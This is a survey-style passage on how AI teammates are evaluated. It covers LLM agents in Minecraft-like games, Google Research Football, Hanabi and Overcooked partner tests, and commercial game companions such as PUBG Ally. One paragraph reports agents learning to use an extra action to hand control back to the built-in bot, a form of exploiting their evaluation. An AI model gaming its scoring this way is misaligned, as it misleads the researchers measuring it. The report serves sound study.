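Eight players tried the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent failed 71 of 216 subtasks, or 33%. Mohan Doss and colleagues sort 52 of the failures by type:

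- 24 came from faulty code;
- 10 from missing or misused tools;
- 7 from misunderstood context;
- 6 from phrases such as "the block I'm looking at";
- 5 from problems with navigation.

These numbers describe GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, but they also show how much the players contributed. If each subtask succeeded independently two times in three, a task with five subtasks would succeed only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the time. Yet most players reached their goals after one or more attempts, by simplifying a request, giving exact coordinates or guiding the agent by hand. Success may therefore depend as much on the player's patience as on the agent, and the eight experts were probably better at working around failures than beginners would be.

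The players also expected the agent to share their view of the world. Some told it to look where they were looking, and several wanted to see what it had stored in its memory. One complained that it should remember a correction the next time. People ordinarily expect these things of a teammate, and counting failed subtasks wouldn't reveal most of them.

### Language models with each other

Researchers can run many more games without human players. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents Alem, a Minecraft-style survival world that runs on its own software. Three agents explore, trade, craft tools and fight across nine levels. They can message each other, and each keeps private notes.

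Alem generates new maps and coordination tasks for every game. Two or three agents may have to strike the same rock in the same timestep, or one may have to start a job that another must finish within a short time. Each agent also has a speciality. On the hard setting, an agent that attempts another's speciality succeeds only 10% of the time, so the team does better if it divides the work by speciality.

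The researchers tested 13 language models, each in teams of three copies. They scored coordination tasks separately from base tasks, which don't require joint action. The table shows selected results on the hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward.

| Team | Base tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
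| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Gemini on base tasks but much worse on coordination, so a combined score would have hidden its main weakness. Gemini matched trained agents without any practice in the game, though it did have the rules, which mattered a great deal. Gemma scored 8.8% on coordination with Alem's coordination rules and cues, but 0.7% with only the rules of the underlying survival game.

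The human result is a rough guide at best, because the three players had helped create the test and played only one session on this setting. They took only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps in their two hours, so they would probably have scored higher with more time. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Tessera then took away the agents' ability to send messages. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on base tasks changed much less. Gemini had used 36% of its messages to arrange when to act, compared with 22% for Gemma. Taking away the private notes lowered Gemini's average to 13.1% but made almost no difference to Gemma, which mostly used them to record facts it could see anyway.

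Three copies of the same model have an advantage over three different models, because they are likely to word their plans and read each other's messages in similar ways. The researchers therefore also tested six mixed teams. They compared each team's score with the average its three models achieved when each played with its own copies. All six mixed teams scored below that average on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points overall, though five scored above it on base tasks.

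This looks like the drop that other agents show in cross-play, but misunderstanding may not be the only cause. When a task needs all three agents at once, the weakest can hold up the other two, so a mixed team may fall below the average even if its members understand each other perfectly. Roles also matter. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% after the researchers rotated the roles, making it the miner.

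## Football and other real-time team games

A footballer may have only a moment to choose between a pass and a shot, while language models in Alem can stop to write each other a message. Team games like football also have opponents, so a team's score depends on each player's skill and the other side's strength, as well as on how well the players work together.

### How Google Research Football works

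In the simulator that Kurach and colleagues released in 2019, two teams of 11 play under the normal rules, with corners, offsides, penalties and yellow and red cards. A full match lasts 3,000 frames, or five minutes at ten frames a second. Players get tired. Those on the same team differ in speed and accuracy, but both teams have the same set of players.

An agent has 19 actions. It can move in eight directions, make a short, long or high pass, shoot, tackle, dribble, sprint or do nothing. The other three actions stop the player moving, sprinting or dribbling. A player keeps running until the agent stops it.

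The agent can receive the state of the match in three formats:

- Pixels: the picture on the screen, which includes the score and a small map of the players.
- Super Mini Map: four grids of 72 by 96 squares that mark the positions of the agent's team, the opponents, the ball and the player that the agent is controlling.
- Floats: a list of 115 numbers, such as the players' coordinates and the direction of the ball.

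Two teams' average winning margins can differ by about seven goals because of the format they use rather than their teamwork. Kurach's team trained the same learning method with each format for 500 million steps against an easy opponent. The trained players won by an average of 5.7 goals with the list of numbers, 7.2 with small grey images and 9.8 with the grids. With grids from several successive frames, which show how the ball is moving, they won by 12.9.

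The simulator has two standard rewards. "Scoring" gives 1 point for a goal scored and subtracts 1 for a goal conceded. An agent early in training may play for a long time without scoring, so "Checkpoint" adds smaller rewards for moving the ball closer to the opponents' goal. It divides the opponents' half into ten regions and gives 0.1 points the first time the team has the ball in each. If the team scores before collecting all ten rewards, it receives the remaining ones at once.

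For example, a team that reaches four regions and then loses the ball has 0.4 points. If it scores from there instead, it has

0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 2 points.

The team gets the same 2 points whether five players passed the ball forward or one player dribbled it all the way.

The opponent is a hand-written bot, and its difficulty setting changes how quickly it reacts and makes decisions. Kurach's team tried three learning methods. Against the hard bot, the best of them won by 3.15 goals on average when trained with Checkpoint rewards, but lost by 0.47 when rewarded only for goals.

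### The Academy scenarios

Full matches take a long time to learn, so the simulator also has 11 practice scenarios, called the Football Academy. Most of them end after 400 frames, or sooner if a team scores, the attackers lose the ball or play stops.

| Type of scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Empty goal (three scenarios) | One player runs at an empty goal, in one case with five opponents chasing |
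| One player and a keeper | The same run with five opponents behind, but with a goalkeeper in front |
| Two attackers (two scenarios) | One starts with the ball at the side and the other in the centre, against a defender and a keeper |
| 3 versus 1 with keeper | Three attackers start at the edge of the penalty box, and the one in the centre has the ball and faces the only defender |
| Counter-attack (two scenarios) | Four attackers run at one or two defenders while everyone else runs back |
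| Corner | A corner kick with both full teams on the pitch |
| Lazy opponents | A full match against opponents who can't move and only intercept balls that come close |

Agents learned the empty-goal scenarios within a million steps. Those scenarios are useful for checking that a learning program works, but they contain no teammate.

### Who controls the other players?

In Kurach and colleagues' main experiments, the agent controls one player at a time, always the one with the ball when its team has possession. Hand-written rules move the teammates, who run towards the ball or forward with the agent's player. The agent therefore has the same simple teammates in training and testing.

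The designers first gave the agent an extra action for switching to another player in defence. They removed it because agents learned to use it to hand control back to the built-in rule-based bot. With that action in place, a learned agent's results could have reflected the bot's defending.

A single policy can also control several players at once. Kurach's team tested policies that controlled one, two or all three attackers in the 3-versus-1 scenario. After 5 million steps, the one-player policy scored highest. After 50 million, the average scores were 0.68 for one player, 0.81 for two and 0.86 for three, out of a maximum of 1. A policy that controls all three attackers chooses all their actions, so it never has to predict what a teammate will do.

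Guessing becomes necessary when each player has its own agent. To make such studies comparable, *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, by Song, Jiang and colleagues, proposed a standard set-up in 2023:

- The tasks are six Academy scenarios with at least two attackers, plus full matches with five or 11 players a side.
- The built-in AI keeps goal, and learned agents control everyone else.
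- Agents use the 19 standard actions. Some earlier studies had added an action that lets the built-in AI choose, and the new standard excludes it.
- Academy attempts end as soon as the attackers lose the ball, and teams in full matches swap sides at half-time.
- Researchers report the percentage of games won.

Song's team then compared seven learning methods, three of which are shown in the table. In IPPO, each agent learns from its own experience. In MAT, one network receives every player's observations and chooses all their moves, during matches as well as in training. QMIX learns to estimate how much each agent's action is worth to the team.

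| Games won (%) | IPPO | MAT | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 versus 1 with keeper | 91.7 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Corner | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 against 5 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| 11 against 11 | 52.7 | 59.7 | 0.0 |

These figures slightly overstate each method's performance because they come from the best point in its training. MAT, the method closest to a single controller for the whole team, did best in seven of the eight tasks.

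The results are dated, and other methods had already done better in the full match with more training or more elaborate rewards. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one of these methods, TiZero, which trained for 45 days by playing against copies of itself on a hand-made series of increasingly difficult tasks. It beat the strongest built-in opponent.

In all these teams, the agents played with the teammates they had trained with. In much of the work on the simulator, the players share one network, so a team of ten agents may be ten copies of it.

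### Why goals don't isolate teamwork

Song's team also looked at how the agents won their full matches. In attack, one key player usually found the weak point in the defence and shot, while teammates drew defenders away. The defenders were more clearly coordinated, moving forward together to catch opponents offside. The researchers had hoped for more passing, and they thought the agents had learned to exploit one particular opponent.

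A small experiment by Kurach and colleagues shows how much an agent's results depend on its opponent. Agent A trained against the built-in bot and beat it by 4.25 goals on average. Agent B trained against A and beat it by 11.93, but lost to the built-in bot by 0.27. B's result against A alone would make it look like a much better football player than it is.

The score may not reflect how little players far from the ball are doing. *R2D-RL* (2026) gives an example from a different simulator, the two-dimensional league of the RoboCup robot football contest. In a full match against an established hand-written team, some of the learned team's players far from the ball kept running in fixed directions and formed no coherent team shape.

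Tests can record how a team plays as well as how often it scores. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) did this for three attackers against three defenders and a keeper. It measured passes as a share of players' actions on the ball, and how long the team held the ball without passing. Agents given an extra reward for influencing their teammates scored more goals, passed more often and held the ball without passing for 42.9% less time. The test covered only ten attempts, and the researchers call it preliminary. Frequent passing also doesn't prove that a team is coordinating, since the passes may serve no purpose.

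### A worked example of a mixed team

In an invented example, two types of agent, A and B, play in attack against the same opponents, and A is more skilful. Two As score 4 goals a match, two Bs score 2, and one A and one B together score 3.

Whether 3 goals is a good result depends on how individual skill turns into goals, which the scores don't reveal.

| How skill turns into goals | What the mixed team should score if it coordinates as well as the pure teams | What its 3 goals would mean |
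|---|---|---|
| Each player adds a separate share | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | Nothing lost |
| The better player scores whatever the partner does | 4 | A goal lost to poor coordination |
| The weaker player holds up every attack | 2 | A goal gained through good coordination |

In all three cases, replacing one B with an A raises the Bs' score from 2 to 3. A company could truthfully advertise that its agent improves a B's results by 50%, even if the two players often got in each other's way.

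A very low score would be easier to interpret. If the mixed team scored only 1 goal, replacing a B with a better player would have made the team worse, which individual skill could hardly explain.

Another approach is to compare A with the best possible partner for B, keeping B and its opponents fixed. Suppose researchers train a best response to B, and the two score 3.75 goals together. A's 3 goals with B are then 3 / 3.75 = 0.8 of what is possible with B. Dividing by the best response's score avoids penalizing A for B's weakness, but the ratio can still be low because A plays badly in general.

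### Football with unfamiliar teammates

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) applied this ratio to the 3-versus-1 scenario. The researchers trained test partners with rewards for particular game events as well as for the team's success, so that the partners would play in different ways. They then trained a best response to each partner and compared it with agents that had never trained with these partners.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play reached only 0.20 of the best-response score, while six methods designed for play with unfamiliar partners reached 0.66 to 0.81. The margins of error for the best five overlap, so the test doesn't establish which of them is best.

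The result shows that agents can fail with unfamiliar teammates in football, as they do in Overcooked, but it leaves the cause unclear. The agents may have had incompatible conventions or, as in the Button Game, their teammates may have led them into situations they had never encountered in training.

More recently, *CooT* tested an agent that learns about its teammates as it plays. The agent replaces one attacker and meets ten unfamiliar pairs of partners, each with its own hidden preferences. It plays 50 games with each pair, starting with no record of them. The network never changes, but it receives a record of the last five games and uses it to predict what a best response would do.

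CooT scored 2.50 goals per 200 steps, averaged over three training runs. Two methods that train with a varied group of partners scored 1.11 and 1.46. An agent that copied the recorded moves of best-response players scored 1.97, but CooT's results varied by 0.59 between runs, so its lead over this agent is uncertain. The average also covers all 50 games with each pair, so it combines how well CooT plays with unfamiliar partners and how quickly it adapts to them.

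Both studies tested their agents with people only in Overcooked, not in football. The best-known evidence on human teammates in fast games comes from other genres.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, and published the results in Science in 2019. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base. Each agent trained with and against others from a population of 30, so it met more varied partners than an agent that plays only with copies of itself.

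Forty people then took part in a tournament with teams of two. The organisers mixed people and agents at random, as teammates and as opponents, on maps that neither had seen before. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the agents reached about 1,600, strong human players 1,300 and average ones 1,050. Under the usual formula, a lead of 300 points means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−300/400)) = 0.85

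where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

Pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than pairs of agents. In the tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time. In a separate test, two professional game testers with 12 hours of practice won about 25% of their games together against one fixed pair of agents. In a survey, tournament participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates.

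As in the invented football example, the pure agent team did best, the pure human team did worst and the mixed team came in between. This pattern could come from an excellent teammate or from an agent that ignored its partner and captured flags alone. The survey is better evidence because its questions were directly about collaboration, though people may think well of any partner who helps them win.

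### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes with different abilities try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a separate copy of the same network. During training, a setting called "team spirit" gradually shifted each copy's reward from its own successes to the average of the team's. In April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

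At the same event, OpenAI showed a game in which both teams were made up of people and copies of the network. OpenAI had trained the network only to beat other bots, and described its ability to play with people as rudimentary. Testers told the company that they felt supported by their AI teammates, learned from them and had fun.

This was a demonstration rather than an experiment. OpenAI didn't compare the mixed teams with teams of equally skilful players who knew each other, so nobody can tell how much playing with unfamiliar partners hurt their performance.

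Carroll and colleagues' objection that individual skill may explain such results applies to both projects. In Dota 2, four superhuman players may win no matter what the fifth does. DeepMind's agents still outperformed people after researchers slowed their reactions and reduced their aiming accuracy to human levels, so their advantage went beyond quick reflexes. But it could still have come from other individual skills, such as finding their way around, defending a base or choosing when to attack.

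The objection doesn't prove that the agents cooperated badly, only that their wins can't settle the question.

### Honor of Kings

Tencent, the company behind Honor of Kings, has studied mixed teams in more detail. The game resembles Dota 2 and also has teams of five. Players need to agree on plans quickly, so Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave people and agents a common language of short commands. Each command consists of a place, something to do there and a time limit, such as "go to the dragon and attack it within the next few seconds".

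An agent in this system receives commands from its teammates, adds one of its own, estimates how much each would help the team, and follows the one it rates highest. A human player can also see the agents' proposals and accept or ignore them. In tests in the real game, the agents worked reasonably well with people of different skill levels and with different numbers of people on the team.

The estimate makes the agent more useful than one that follows every order, since people sometimes give bad orders. It also makes the agent harder to evaluate. When an agent ignores a command, it may have judged correctly that the plan was poor, or it may have misjudged its partner's intentions. Counting obeyed commands would not distinguish between these cases.

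A second study by Gao and colleagues (2024) questioned whether winning should be the only aim. A strong agent may take over the game and leave its human partner with little to do. The team therefore rewarded agents for helping people achieve their own goals in the game, using the difference

human gain = what the person achieved with the agent's help − what the person would have achieved anyway.

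Without the second term, an agent would earn a reward just for being teamed with a skilful person, who achieves a lot with any partner. The researchers had to estimate this term because nobody can observe the same match both with and without the agent's help.

The agents also had to remain able to win. In tests, human players achieved more of their goals with these agents than with agents trained only to win, and preferred them. This addresses part of Carroll's objection, because the measure counts what the partner does rather than the agent's own kills or captures. The result still doesn't show that the two understood each other, because a powerful agent can help its partner by clearing the way.

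### PUBG Ally: a teammate with a voice

Game companies have started to offer artificial teammates that people can talk to. The most fully described is PUBG Ally, which the South Korean company Krafton made for its shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds. Players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one team is left. KRAFTON (2025) promised a partner that would discuss strategy, bring items on request, help revive teammates and make its own decisions.

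Krafton opened a two-week public test on 17 June 2026, in which each player formed a team of two with an AI character called Ella. The system runs on the player's own computer. NVIDIA, the chip company that developed it with Krafton, says it needs a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

In an interview that NVIDIA published, Krafton's research lead Hyunseung Kim and project manager Yujeong Son explained how the parts fit together. Suppose a player asks for a Beryl, a type of rifle:

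1. A speech recogniser turns the request into text.
2. A small language model decides what it needs to know and calls tools that read the game's data. One tool lists nearby items, and another describes Ella's own condition in a sentence such as "HP 78%, inside the safe zone."
3. The model chooses a reply and an action.
4. A speech program reads out the reply. A behaviour tree, which is a set of hand-written rules, carries out the action.
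5. If an enemy appears, the behaviour tree moves, aims and shoots without waiting for the language model.

The language model can also act on events in the match without being asked. Krafton tried larger models that ran on remote servers, but the delay often made them too slow for a fight. The small model has 2 billion parameters and learned from examples that a larger model had written.

To make the task manageable, Krafton limited the test to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items. Ally keeps a record of each player between matches. One player asked it to look out for a Beryl, and from the next match on it found one unprompted. Players in the Minecraft study had wanted this kind of memory from their agent.

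The division of labour makes Ally harder to judge as a teammate. Hand-written rules do the aiming, so better aim could win more matches without Ally understanding its partner any better. A misunderstanding could come from the speech recogniser, the language model or the rules that carry out the model's decision.

### What Krafton measured and what it has not published

According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, Krafton tested Ally by renting whole internet cafés and having more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with versions in development.

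The developers first scored each version with a weighted sum of measurements of its speech and actions. Testers' rankings of the versions differed significantly from what this score predicted. The developers then released several versions with each update, asked for feedback and adjusted the weights to match what players cared about.

This is probably the project's most useful finding for test designers. The developers knew the game well and had detailed records of every match, yet they misjudged what makes a good teammate. But a formula adjusted to one group's preferences may fit another group less well, so the new weights would need testing with people who hadn't helped set them.

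Krafton's head of game AI research told reporters that players dislike bots that are too good, and that the aim is a humanlike character people want as a partner (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). Krafton therefore doesn't want Ally to win as often as possible. Gao's team had come to a similar view of agents that take over a match.

None of these accounts gives a win rate, an average survey rating or the final weights, or compares Ally with a human partner or an ordinary bot. A Krafton talk on 10 November, in the *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) session of the AI and Games Conference, offered lessons from tests with real players and the public release, but its abstract contains no figures.

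Even a published win rate from the June test would have shown little about how well Ella plays. TechRadar reports that players with an AI teammate faced other pairs of one person and one AI. If 30 such pairs play a match and one wins, the average win rate is 1/30, or 3.3%, regardless of Ella's skill. For win rates to be informative, Krafton would have to let different versions of Ella compete in the same match, or put pairs with Ella against pairs of two people.

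### Ubisoft's Teammates

The French game company Ubisoft presented Teammates, an experimental first-person shooter, in November 2025. The player searches an enemy base for missing members of a resistance group. Two AI squadmates, Pablo and Sofia, follow spoken orders. A voice assistant called Jaspar points out enemies and objects, explains the story and can change the game's settings.

Ubisoft ran a closed test of the game with a few hundred players. Its announcement described what the characters could do and what the developers hoped to learn, but gave no figures for how often the characters understood an order, how often players finished the mission or how players rated the characters. Researchers could use the game's design to measure some of this by giving each player the same mission, recording every order and checking whether the squadmates did what the player meant. They would still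 have to ask players what they meant, because an order such as "cover me" doesn't specify where to stand or when to shoot.

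## Scoring an agent with AI partners and imitated humans

Krafton could ask more than 1,000 people to play with its AI teammate, but few research groups can do that. A group that trains dozens of agents also has to decide which ones are worth testing with people. Researchers therefore score their agents with artificial partners first, which may be agents from other training runs, agents that learned by other methods, or programs that imitate human players.

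### Cross-play between training runs

Suppose researchers train S pairs of agents for a two-player game, using one method and changing only the seed. Each run produces a policy for each seat. As before, J(π¹_A, π²_B) is the average score when run A supplies the first player and run B the second. Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of two runs as the average over both seatings:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A) ].

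The seating matters when the players have different jobs, as in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen.

For a whole method, the researchers fill in a table with S rows and S columns. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores:

average self-play = (1/S) × the sum of J(π¹_i, π²_i) over all runs i

average cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of J(π¹_i, π²_j) over all i ≠ j.

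The following scores are invented, for a game with a maximum of 25 points.

| | Second player from run A | Second player from run B | Second player from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player from run A | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| First player from run B | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| First player from run C | 0 | 2 | 24 |

The self-play average is (20 + 22 + 24) / 3 = 22. The cross-play average is (18 + 2 + 16 + 4 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7, so the gap is 15 points.

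No pair of runs scores close to the average of about 7. A and B get 17 together, while C gets 1 with A and 3 with B. C has the best self-play score, so a researcher who kept only the run with the highest self-play score would have picked the worst partner. Researchers should publish the full table when they can, because it is more informative than the average.

Cross-play can also miss a problem when there are only a few runs. If a game has two equally good conventions and each run settles on one at random, three runs will all end up with the same one a quarter of the time, and their cross-play will show no gap. With eight runs, the chance is below 1%. Wolski's team trained eight runs per version for this reason, although a single run in Yokai took up to nine hours.

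Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the usual margin of error for cross-play is also wrong, because researchers tend to treat every off-diagonal cell as a separate measurement. The invented table has six such cells, but run C takes part in four of them, so one odd run lowers most of the scores.

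Using each run in only one pairing fixes this. The standard error of the average cross-play score is then s/√m, where m is the number of pairings and s is the standard deviation of their scores. But a two-player game then requires 2m training runs. Forkel's team used the flawed estimate for its own main Hanabi results, partly because each two-player run took more than 40 hours.

With more than two players, cross-play puts a different run in every seat, and the scores can fall much further. In the same study, agents from ordinary self-play training in Hanabi had these averages:

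| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

A small gap doesn't always mean that agents are good partners. Two agents that never score have no gap. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only by making training so random that the agents no longer learned to play. Agents that play well with each other may still play badly with other partners. Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents trained with high randomness, which averaged 24.43 in cross-play but only 11.64 with a bot that imitates people.

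### Partners kept out of training

Researchers can get a wider range of partners by setting aside a pool of agents that the tested agent never meets in training. The team that released the Hanabi Learning Environment in 2019 proposed a protocol for this:

1. Collect partners with varied strategies, either hand-written or learned.
2. Pick one partner and show the tested agent ten games that this partner played with its own copies.
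3. Let the tested agent take a random seat in that team for a single game.
4. Reset the agent, so that it remembers nothing from the trial.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times for each partner, with at least 100 different sets of sample games.
6. Report the average score and its spread, next to the score that the partner gets with its own copies.

The agent can use the sample games to try to work out its partner's conventions. For example, an observer could notice over ten games that one ACHA agent's partner tends to discard its fourth card after a colour hint.

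The protocol's designers considered two harder versions, in which the agent would either play ten warm-up games instead of watching sample games, or start with no information and be judged on its first ten games. They chose sample games because these show the agent what correct coordination with its partner looks like, so the test can focus on reading intentions. Providing these games makes the test different from zero-shot coordination. It also means the test has no exact equivalent with human partners, who can't supply recordings of games with copies of themselves.

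The designers' own agents had no way to learn from sample games, so their very low scores with unfamiliar partners in 2019 show mismatched conventions rather than a failed attempt to adapt.

In games with three to five players, the protocol fills all the other seats with copies of one partner, because two different partners from the pool might misunderstand each other and lose the game through no fault of the tested agent. A four-player score under this protocol isn't comparable with the cross-play score of 0.31 above, which comes from teams of four agents that weren't trained together.

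The designers also recommend pairing the pool's members with each other to check that they differ. Partners that all play well together probably share a convention, and adding more of them doesn't make the pool more varied. For instance, separate Rainbow runs learned nearly the same strategy, so the 2019 team put only one of them in its pool.

An agent's average score can depend heavily on the mix of partners in the test pool. Suppose an agent scores 20 with partners that share its convention and 0 with all others. It would average 18 in a pool where nine of the ten partners share its convention, but only 10 in a pool where five do.

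Low scores between the pool's members can also come from a partner that plays badly with everyone, so they don't prove that the variety is useful. This is why the protocol requires each partner's score with copies of itself.

### Cloned cooks in Overcooked

None of these partners has to act like a person. Carroll and colleagues built partners that did in their 2019 Overcooked study, using behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions.

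They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and recorded pairs of people in each of the five kitchens. After discarding games that were too short or scored very badly, they had about 16 per kitchen (from 12 in Forced Coordination to 17 in Asymmetric Advantages), each about 1,200 timesteps long. They then made the clones as follows:

1. They split each kitchen's games at random into two groups.
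2. They separated every game into two records, one for each cook.
3. They trained a clone on each group. It receives 64 facts about the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion is, and gives a probability for each of the six actions.
4. They used one clone to train agents and kept the other for testing.

The second clone serves as a human proxy, a program that plays like people and takes their place in a test. It is needed because an agent tested only with the clone it practised with could score well by exploiting that clone's mistakes.

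The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. The researchers also trained five versions of each clone and picked by hand a pair in which the test clone scored slightly higher. Clones usually play worse than the people they copy, so choosing a stronger test clone was meant to make the test partner more realistic. Most clones paired with their own copies scored about as well as average people in three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

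Carroll's team compared six agents:

| Agent | How it learns or chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Practises with its own copies |
| Population | Practises in a group of three, where altered copies of the best agent replace the worst |
| Joint planner | Plans the best moves for both cooks, takes one step and plans again |
| Clone-trained | Learns a best response to the training clone |
| Clone-based planner | Plans its own moves, using the training clone to predict its partner's |
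| Training clone | Copies people, with no further training |

Each agent then played with the test clone. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with the test clone, and had trouble even matching the training clone's score with it. The clone-trained agent scored clearly higher than both.

To allow for the test clone's weaknesses, the researchers also trained an agent with that clone and used that agent's score as a "gold standard". The self-play agents fell far short of this standard too. The agent trained with the other clone came closer, and its remaining shortfall reflects the differences between the two clones.

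Planning was fast enough to use in only two kitchens. In those, a planner that could predict the test clone exactly did well, but the planner that relied on the training clone often got caught in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both it and its partner always chose the move they rated highest, so neither broke the loop. The two clones had learned from the same kind of players in the same kitchen, but they still differed enough to make the plan fail. A model of human behaviour can therefore make an agent worse if the agent relies on it too heavily.

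### The same kinds of agent with people

Carroll's team then recruited 60 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population or clone-trained.

With human partners, the pattern seen with the clones appeared again, but less strongly. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens it did better with people than people did with each other.

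The result depends partly on the researchers' decision to remove 41 games, including some in which the person did nothing and many in which the person watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these players, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find out what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), while the lead over the population agent remained significant.

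Carroll and colleagues suggest that the difference was smaller with people because people adapted to the agents, which the clone couldn't do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to carry soup along one path, even when someone stood in the way. A person can learn to keep that path clear. In Coordination Ring, agents that acted as if everyone would go round in one direction kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

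If this is right, a test with a clone exaggerates the harm that a rigid agent does, because a real partner would learn to work around the agent. The clone-trained agent gains less from people's flexibility because it has fewer odd habits for them to work around and never learned to make use of a partner who adapts.

The researchers attribute the clone-trained agent's poorer results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the weak clones in those layouts. They also improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the simulation and user study scores come from slightly different agents. The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

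### Human proxies for Hanabi

Sixteen games are very few to learn from. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) built four proxies for human players, two for each team size, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, where people play Hanabi online.

The researchers began with behavioural cloning. The clone has a memory, so it can use a player's whole game so far to predict the next move. They shuffled the colours during training, because a strategy that works for red cards should work for blue ones.

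Even with this much data, the clones broke down easily. The two-player clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. The three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%. A clone that makes a mistake may reach a position that no human player in its data faced, so it has no human move to copy.

The second stage was reinforcement learning through self-play, starting from the clone. To keep the proxy from drifting into conventions of its own, the researchers minimised a combined loss:

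L = (1 − λ) × L_RL + λ × D_KL(clone ‖ proxy).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the proxy towards higher scores. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's choices have moved from the clone's. In any given position it is

D_KL = the sum over all moves a of clone(a) × ln[ clone(a) / proxy(a) ],

where clone(a) and proxy(a) are the probabilities that each gives to move a. The weight λ sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to the clone. It was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

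For an invented example, suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time in some position and discards 20% of the time. A proxy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. If it moves to 50% each, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

If the proxy reverses the clone's preference, to 20% and 80%, the figure rises to 0.83. The figure grows without limit as the proxy's probability of making a move that the clone often makes approaches zero, so abandoning a common human habit carries a large penalty.

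When paired with copies of themselves, the finished two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97, three to four points more than their clones, and scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about 14 to 16 points more than their clones.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two-player agents from one clone with different values of λ. The table shows some of the results, which come from 5,000 games per agent and a set of human games the clone had not seen.

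| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

The clone predicted 67% of moves. With λ at 0 or 0.01, the agents scored much higher than the clone when paired with copies of themselves, but played badly with the clone. Starting from human play was evidently not enough to keep them human-like, and the change did not show in their self-play scores.

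### Checking that the proxies play like people

The challenge's researchers checked the four proxies in several ways:

- **Play with the clones.** Teams of proxies and clones scored higher than clones alone, so the proxies had kept conventions that the clones could follow.
- **Predicting moves.** In unseen human games, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones. The person's move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' first choice was right in only 43% and 44% of cases.
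- **Habits.** When a hint was possible, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- **A game read move by move.** In one two-player game, 58 of 66 moves followed the players' conventions. Several mistakes looked human, such as confusing two conventions that apply in similar positions.

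These checks make it likely that the second stage preserved most of what the clones had learned. They are weaker evidence that the proxies would respond to an unfamiliar agent as people would. Two players can give hints equally often but mean different things by them, so matching averages prove little. The prediction test uses positions that people reached while playing with other people, but an unfamiliar agent may give a hint that nobody in the dataset would have given. None of the four checks shows that a proxy would then react as a person would.

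### The two-player leaderboard

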